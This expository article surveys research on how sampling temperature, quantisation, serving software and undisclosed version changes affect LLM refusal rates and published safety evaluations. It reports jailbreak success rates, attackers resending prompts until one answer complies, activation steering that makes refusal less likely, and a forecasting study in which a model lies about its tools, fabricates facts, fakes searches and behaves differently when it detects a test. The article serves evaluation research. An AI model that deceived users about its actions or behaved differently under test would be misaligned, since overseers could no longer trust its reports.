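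The average stays the same here only because the borderline prompts that the model usually answers balance those it usually refuses. If the model answered all 16 with probability 30%, it would comply with 18.8 prompts on average at temperature 0.7 but only 14 under greedy decoding. The six models that Xie and colleagues retested with greedy decoding fulfilled between 18% and 68% of the instructions, so they probably had borderline prompts of both kinds. A model that refuses nearly everything has few prompts that it usually answers, so a greedy test is more likely to understate its failures.

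In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always increased the average harmfulness of Llama-based models but had no discernible effect on Mistral-based ones. This may be because Mistral 7B, which fulfilled about two-thirds of the instructions in *SORRY-Bench*, had more prompts on which sampling could produce extra refusals.

The broadest comparison is *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026), which tested nine models at three precisions and six temperatures from 0 to 1. Six other models judged the roughly 322,000 answers. The average attack success rate often changed only modestly with temperature, but the instability of individual decisions rose sharply in vulnerable models, reaching 53.0% at temperature 1 by the paper's measure.

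### How many answers a verdict needs

Most safety benchmarks take one answer per prompt. Larsen found that one answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of all 20 answers to the same prompt 92.5% of the time. The next table compares one or three answers with the majority of five at a fixed temperature.

| Answers per prompt | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
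| Three | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |

Larsen therefore recommends one answer per prompt under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at high ones. The 98.7% shows that one greedy answer predicts other greedy answers well. Each column compares answers at the same temperature, so the figure is not evidence that a greedy test predicts behaviour at temperature 1. The figures are also somewhat inflated, since the majority of five includes the answers being checked.

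A majority label also summarises risk poorly, because an attacker needs only one harmful answer. In the 9-to-1 example, the majority label is "refuse" at every temperature in the table, even at temperature 2, where the model complies a quarter of the time. Larsen found at least one fully compliant answer in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model. For half of these 454, an attacker would need two attempts or fewer on average.

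*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) sampled 100 answers per prompt from a small Gemma model at each temperature. Harmful and incoherent answers both counted as failures, and the failure rate was 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. In a second experiment, four models including GPT-4o answered about 225 prompts. Some models that scored similarly on a test with three answers per prompt had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two under repeated sampling.

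Three random answers per prompt give the same expected average failure rate as a hundred, so tests with few answers do not systematically underestimate that average, contrary to Broadwater's conclusion. Extra answers reduce the noise in the estimate and increase the share of prompts with at least one observed failure. A tester who wants only the average rate can therefore run more prompts instead of repeating them, but finding out which prompts are dangerous requires repetition.

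Even greedy tests do not give exactly the same responses each time on ordinary serving software, because rounding errors vary with the other requests in a batch. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that only 12% to 58% of greedy responses were identical from one run to the next. The verdict changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases, but the changes nearly cancelled out in the average. Kaya, using different software, regenerated 100 greedy replies from each of two models and got identical text every time. The variation therefore comes from how the software runs the model, and testers can avoid it.

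### The same weights at lower precision

Providers often serve a quantised copy of a model to save memory and time. Prasad and Pal found that 4-bit weights left the success rate of attacks unchanged or lowered it for seven of their nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model at full precision, where the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Lower precision and higher temperature generally did not worsen each other's effects.

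Kaya looked more closely at three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using greedy decoding throughout. In one test, each model received 562 harmful requests and had to continue a compliant reply whose first eight tokens were already written. In the other, it received 400 jailbreak prompts, written to talk a model out of refusing, and started its own reply. The table compares quantised copies of each model with the original, with changes in compliance in percentage points.

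| Model | 8-bit, forced start: change in compliance | 8-bit, forced start: prompts with a new label | 4-bit, forced start: change in compliance | 4-bit, jailbreaks: change in compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.7 | 9.6% | +6.2 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −1.2 | 10.1% | 0.0 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.2 | 3.0% | −1.6 | +3.8 |

The 8-bit copies show the same pattern as the temperature tests, with up to a tenth of prompts changing label and almost no change in the average. Among the 4-bit results, only the +6.2 and the −10.3 were statistically significant. Llama's 4-bit copy had lower compliance, but it also refused more harmless requests written like jailbreaks, so the drop was not simply an improvement in safety.

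To test whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect, Kaya shuffled the rounding errors among the weights or replaced them with random noise of equal size. These changes moved compliance by up to several points in either direction, but the average shift was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the direction of the shift, and scaling them up or down changed behaviour almost in proportion. The original shift therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding errors.

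Two 4-bit copies of the same model contain different rounding errors and can refuse at different rates, which helps explain why studies of quantisation disagree. The popular Q4_K_M format did not shift compliance with jailbreaks in Llama or Qwen2.5-3B, but another 4-bit format lowered Llama's compliance by 16.0 points. Kaya also cites an audit in which refusal rates changed by up to 57 points in some quantised copies, but by no more than 3 in any Q4_K_M copy.

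Ordinary quality checks do not reliably detect these shifts. When Kaya applied only half of Llama's rounding error, the probabilities it gave to ordinary text hardly changed, but compliance with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 points. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou found a similar problem in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, where they left the weights unchanged and quantised the cache, which stores the model's calculations about earlier tokens. They tested eleven models with up to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts and found no single number of bits that was safe for every model. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, rose by only 3%.

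Similar flips occur in tests of social bias. *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) studied 50 quantised models and found that up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased with no change in the overall bias score. The switches were strongly related to the model's uncertainty.

### Keeping greedy refusals at high temperatures

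Some developers want high temperatures because they produce more varied stories or attempts at a problem. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to sample at high temperatures without losing the refusals that greedy decoding would give.

For each prompt, the program starts generating an answer greedily and, after every token, compares the text with a list of refusal openings such as "I'm sorry". If the text no longer matches any of them, the program discards it and samples a new answer from the original prompt at the chosen temperature. If the greedy answer still matches when it ends, the program returns it to the user.

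Howard and colleagues tested seven models with up to 27 billion parameters on 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts, drawing ten samples per prompt at each temperature. The table gives results at temperature 2.

| Measure | Ordinary sampling | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy refusals kept, average | 91.9% | 98.3% |
| Greedy refusals kept, Qwen3.8-27B on jailbreak-style prompts | 84.0% | 96.1% |
| Greedily refused prompts answered at least once in ten samples, range across models | 14.5–38.2% | 1.5–11.9% |

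An average of 91.9% at temperature 2 is consistent with a very high refusal rate at temperature 1. By the odds calculation, a model that refuses 99% of the time at temperature 1 refuses about 91% of the time at temperature 2.

The gate adds little delay because most non-refusal answers stop matching the list within a few tokens, and the program reuses its processing of the prompt. It increased the median response time for these answers by 2.2% to 4.3%, whereas generating a full greedy answer first nearly doubled it. A variant that predicts the greedy decision from the model's internal activations added at most 0.5%.

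Most of the refusals the gate missed used wording outside its list. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gate missed about 20% of greedy refusals. The model still refused most of those prompts when sampled at temperature 2, so only 4.3% of its greedy refusals were lost.

With the gate, some results of a greedy safety test still hold at a high temperature. When the gate detects a refusal, the deployed model gives the greedy answer, so an attacker gains nothing by resending the same prompt, provided the greedy answer repeats exactly. The gate adds no protection if the greedy answer is harmful, and it preserves mistaken refusals of harmless requests.

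It also leaves sampling unchanged for prompts whose greedy answer is harmless. At temperature 2, 0.7% to 1.4% of ordinary samples for these prompts were harmful. Howard and colleagues consider this a low risk, but it is 70 to 140 times the 1 in 10,000 rate that a developer of a widely used system might want to rule out.

### Estimating failures too rare for ordinary tests

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1 to each of 313 harmful requests that were not written as jailbreaks. The table compares the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer with the result of a single greedy answer to each.

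| Model | One greedy answer (%) | 10,000 answers at T = 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

The 74.0% is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000, rather than the share of answers that were harmful. It is also sensitive to mistakes by the judge, which is another language model. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 on average, a request with no harmful answers would still have a 63% chance of being counted. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make errors.

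Taking 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so they use importance sampling. They draw k answers from a deliberately unsafe version u of the model and weight each one by its probability under the original model p:

$$\hat q=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i)}{u(y_i)}\,h(y_i),$$

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 draws and the unsafe version does so half the time. If every harmful answer is 5,000 times as probable under u, each gets a weight of 0.0002. Among 500 draws, about 250 are harmful, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 0.0001. In 500 draws from the original model, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing any harmful answer.

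Angell and colleagues make the unsafe version by adding a vector to the model's internal activations, which makes refusal less likely. The weights given to the answers vary, and a few large ones can dominate the estimate. The researchers can limit this by blending the two models' token probabilities or by letting the original model take over after the first tokens. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

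In principle, the same formula could use a test at one temperature to estimate results at another, with u as the tested sampler and p as the deployed one. The weights would become very uneven for long answers because the ratios multiply across tokens. As with truncated rollouts, reweighting also cannot recover failures that greedy or truncated sampling could not produce in the test.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, not the unsafe version. The method regularly shifts sampling towards partial answers that seem more likely to end in failure, based on the model's internal activations.

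Another approach divides the path to a failure into stages and multiplies their probabilities. For example, four stages with a probability of 0.1 each give a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses this approach and proposes a score for such estimates. The score stays finite when a method returns an estimate of exactly zero, as direct sampling often does, and testers can set it to penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

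An accurate estimate for one wording of a request may not hold for another. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.0002 to 0.45 with the most harmful rewrite. Rewording a request can thus have a far larger effect than temperature did in most of the tests above.

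A developer therefore needs to estimate the risk across many requests. If F(τ) is the share of requests whose probability of a harmful answer is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n .$$

If one request in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new requests will exceed it. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their rewritten requests and predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates further, from 900 requests to 90,000. For misuse, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Both methods assume that the new requests come from the same distribution as the tested ones.

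### Larger models and agents

Most of this evidence comes from small open models. Larsen's largest has 12 billion parameters and Kaya's has 4 billion. Xu and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion parameters, but they varied cache precision, not temperature. Among the tests that compared refusals at several temperatures, only Broadwater's included a proprietary model, GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. None covered the strongest models of 2026, so it is unknown whether those models flip less often.

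Outside researchers cannot always run these tests on proprietary models. Xie and colleagues had to test OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini at temperature 1 because they could not change it through the interface. Some newer Gemini models ignore the temperature set in a request. Angell and colleagues' method requires the model's weights, so only the developer of a proprietary model could use it on that model.

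The temperature comparisons also tested single replies, not agents that carry out a task over many steps. If an agent makes 50 independent decisions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful action, about 5% of tasks include at least one harmful action. Real decisions are not independent, because an early mistake can make later mistakes more or less likely. Angell and colleagues show how importance sampling could extend to conversations with several turns, but this would require simulating a user and multiplying the weights from every turn. They tested only single replies from models that do not reason before answering.

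## Published safety evaluations and the systems people use

Most people who use a proprietary model have to rely on safety tests that others ran. Developers publish many of the results in system cards, which accompany a new model and describe its tests and risks. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* that influential benchmarks score a model's outputs under fixed inputs. The answers a user gets also depend on the provider's sampler, serving software, safety filters and system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation).

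### Matching a test to a served model

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, examined whether public documentation lets an outsider connect a safety evaluation to the system in use. It covered seven model developers and six hosting companies, which run models for customers. To meet the audit's chain-of-custody criterion, a provider must publish the exact version it tested, show users a version identifier in its programming interface (API), and explain which changes in behaviour lead to a new evaluation or narrow the earlier safety claims. None of the 13 providers met the criterion in full.

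The audit also ran four small tests on live services. Behaviour varied with the type of response, the language, the date and the service used to reach the model. Because no provider publicly tied its service to a specific tested version, the audit could not determine what caused these differences, such as new weights or a different sampler.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, give a more detailed breakdown for nine developers.

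| What an outsider can find | Developers out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Version labels in the API | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| A documented way to request a version that will not change | 5 |
| The exact version that the developer tested | 1 |
| A way to match an API response to a specific evaluation | 0 |

Anthropic is the only developer that names the tested version. Outsiders still have to trust the version label, because there is no public way to confirm that the deployed weights, system prompt and filters match the tested system. These scores measure disclosure, so a zero is not evidence that a provider serves a different system from the one it tested.

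A provider can change a model without changing its name. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" in its API while the model behind it went through ten releases in 19 months. The same model can also behave differently when different companies serve it. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not.

Precision is even harder to find out. Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI discloses it for individual models. Together AI runs OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq serves the same weights at an undisclosed precision. Two low-precision copies of a model can refuse at different rates, so a safety result from one host may not hold for the other.

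Testing the service from outside is an unreliable substitute for disclosure. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, statistical tests on a model's answers need many queries and miss subtle substitutions, and tests that use token probabilities fail because of ordinary variation in inference. The hosting company Replicate offers a better method by identifying each deployment with a hash, a short code computed from its contents. A tester who records the hash can later confirm that Replicate is still serving the same deployment, but would also have to record any temperature sent with the request.

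### What the documents state about sampling

A reader who knows which version of a model was evaluated may still not know which sampler was used. Abraham and Bucknall examined the cards for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Digital Applied (2026), a company, reports the settings used for the coding results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5. The table compares these statements with the main setting of SORRY-Bench, the refusal benchmark described earlier.

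| Document | What it states | What that leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 card | Results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" | Which dated API version produced them |
| Gemini 3 Pro card | Results under the name of the model family | Which exact version produced them |
| Claude Opus 4.7 card | Tests used the final released version, but some dangerous-capability figures are the highest across several internal versions | What the released version alone would score on those tests |
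| Claude Fable 5 card, coding results | Maximum effort, default sampling, average of five trials | The temperature and truncation behind the default |
| SORRY-Bench | Temperature 0.7 | The sampler that each provider's customers get |

None of these statements gives the numerical precision. Taking the highest figure across versions makes sense for dangerous capabilities, because the developer wants to know the worst case. But some internal versions had their safeguards removed, so the figures do not describe the model that customers use.

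The Fable 5 entry includes a newer setting, effort, which controls how much the model reasons and acts before it answers. Digital Applied reports scores of about 11.5% at low effort and 30.9% at maximum effort on a set of hard programming tasks, so a result at maximum effort is a poor guide to how the model performs at low effort. The settings in a card can also be wrong at first. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic corrected the effort level for the model's best result on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, from maximum to high.

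### Forecasting failures from real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, point out that most safety evaluations give little evidence of how often a failure will occur in use, because testers usually write or select prompts to provoke failures. The OpenAI team instead takes real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. An automated grader checks these replies, and the forecast for a given failure is the share of replies that show it. After release, the same grader checks the model's real replies.

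For GPT-5.4, the team forecast 20 behaviours. Eleven were types of harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the others were types of deception or evasion, such as inventing a tool's results. The table gives six of the forecasts as rates per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means that the model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

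| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The team revised its forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, but before looking at the production results. Across three releases, it compared the simulation with OpenAI's standard tests on difficult prompts, which cover only harmful content. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the standard tests in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2.

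The worst forecast, for calculator hacking, was too low by a factor of 21. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies in conversations from its own deployment. Because the weights and the kinds of conversation were the same, any remaining difference between simulation and production had to come mainly from how the replies were generated. Without that difference, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the same weights must have produced calculator hacking at least eight times as often in production as in the simulation.

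Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a sampling pipeline that differed from the production one, a problem they have since fixed. They don't give the temperature, truncation or precision of either pipeline, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Poorly simulated tools may also have contributed, since calculator hacking involves the browser.

Tools are a bigger problem for coding agents, because an unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The team therefore had another model simulate the tools and gave it access to the original conversation, the code and records of past tool use. A GPT-5.4-based judge misidentified the simulated run as the real one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

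Using real conversations also makes a test harder to recognise, which matters because models sometimes behave differently when they detect one. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of those in the standard evaluations.

A forecast can become outdated even if the model's name stays the same. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this variation. Like other tests that sample directly, the method also misses very rare failures, such as a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations.

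Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Those tests still used OpenAI's own access to the models. An outsider would normally have to generate replies through the API. Abraham and Bucknall checked whether seven developers disclose which exact version their chatbot runs, and none do.

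### Giving every customer the same sampler

A provider can also reduce the mismatch by no longer letting customers choose the sampler. Anthropic did this in stages. According to its upgrade instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted a temperature or a top-p value but not both. In April 2026, Anthropic removed temperature, top-p and top-k from Claude Opus 4.7. Requests that include any of them return an error, according to the *Model Migration Guide* for Anthropic's API. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same removal for the later Claude Sonnet 5.

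The *Model Migration Guide* does not give safety or consistent testing as a reason for not letting customers set the temperature. It recommends that developers guide the model through the prompt instead, asking for variety if they want it, or tightening the prompt and using low effort if they want repeatable answers. It also notes that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs. OpenAI's o1 models and some newer Gemini models do not let customers set the temperature either.

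If the API provider fixes the sampler, tests run through the API use the same temperature as customers' requests, and an attacker can't choose a riskier one. But the answers are still random, so an attacker can succeed by resending the same request.

Customers lose temperature 0 as a simple way to make outputs more repeatable. In the forum post *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer asked how to replace it and argued that the change should have come with a transition period.

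Random sampling also makes outside testing harder. If an update raises a model's rate of compliance with one request from 10% to 20%, a tester needs about 200 sampled answers from before the update and 200 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. If greedy decoding were perfectly repeatable, any change in the reply would show that something in the system had changed. In practice the difference between the two methods is smaller, because greedy replies on ordinary serving software often vary between runs.

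Testers may not notice that their settings have no effect. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, ignores the removed settings for Opus 4.7 instead of returning an error. A tester who requests temperature 0 there gets ordinary sampled answers and could publish them as the results of greedy decoding.

Customers can still change the policy through the effort setting, and its default can change between models. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort, whereas Opus 5 defaulted to high, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. A customer who changes only the model name in a request may therefore change the effort level too. Safety evaluators have to test every available level, or at least state which one they used.

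Even when customers cannot change the sampler, the provider can. Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers disclose changes to parts of the deployed system, such as filters, system prompts and the amount of computation per answer. They also want providers to update the documentation when behaviour on a large set of prompts shifts beyond a threshold. This could reveal a change of sampler, although their examples of changes to disclose do not include temperature or truncation. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, a 2026 position paper, recommends that researchers who rely on these APIs publish a small set of checks, for example on refusals, alongside their results.

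Contracts can hinder independent checks. Six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's audit either restrict benchmarking directly or prohibit competing uses in terms broad enough to cover it. The two researchers call for legal protection for public-interest testing.

### Why this does not work for downloadable models

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot control how users sample from it, because anyone can run the weights in their own software. Building a temperature into the weights would not stop users from changing it. In most models, dividing the final layer's weights by 0.6 makes sampling at temperature 1 equivalent to sampling the original model at 0.6, but a user can recover the original distribution by setting the temperature to about 1.67. Users can also quantise the weights, change the truncation or train the model to stop refusing. Abraham and Bucknall's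 disclosure proposal mainly covers hosted services, where the provider controls the deployment.

Outsiders can test an open-weight model much more thoroughly than a closed one. They can confirm that they have the published files, choose the sampler, software and precision themselves, and publish every setting so that others can repeat the test. The developer can report refusal rates for a range of settings, as Prasad and Pal did for 18 combinations of precision and temperature. A company that offers the model to the public can start from the closest tested combination, but it still has to test the combination it serves.
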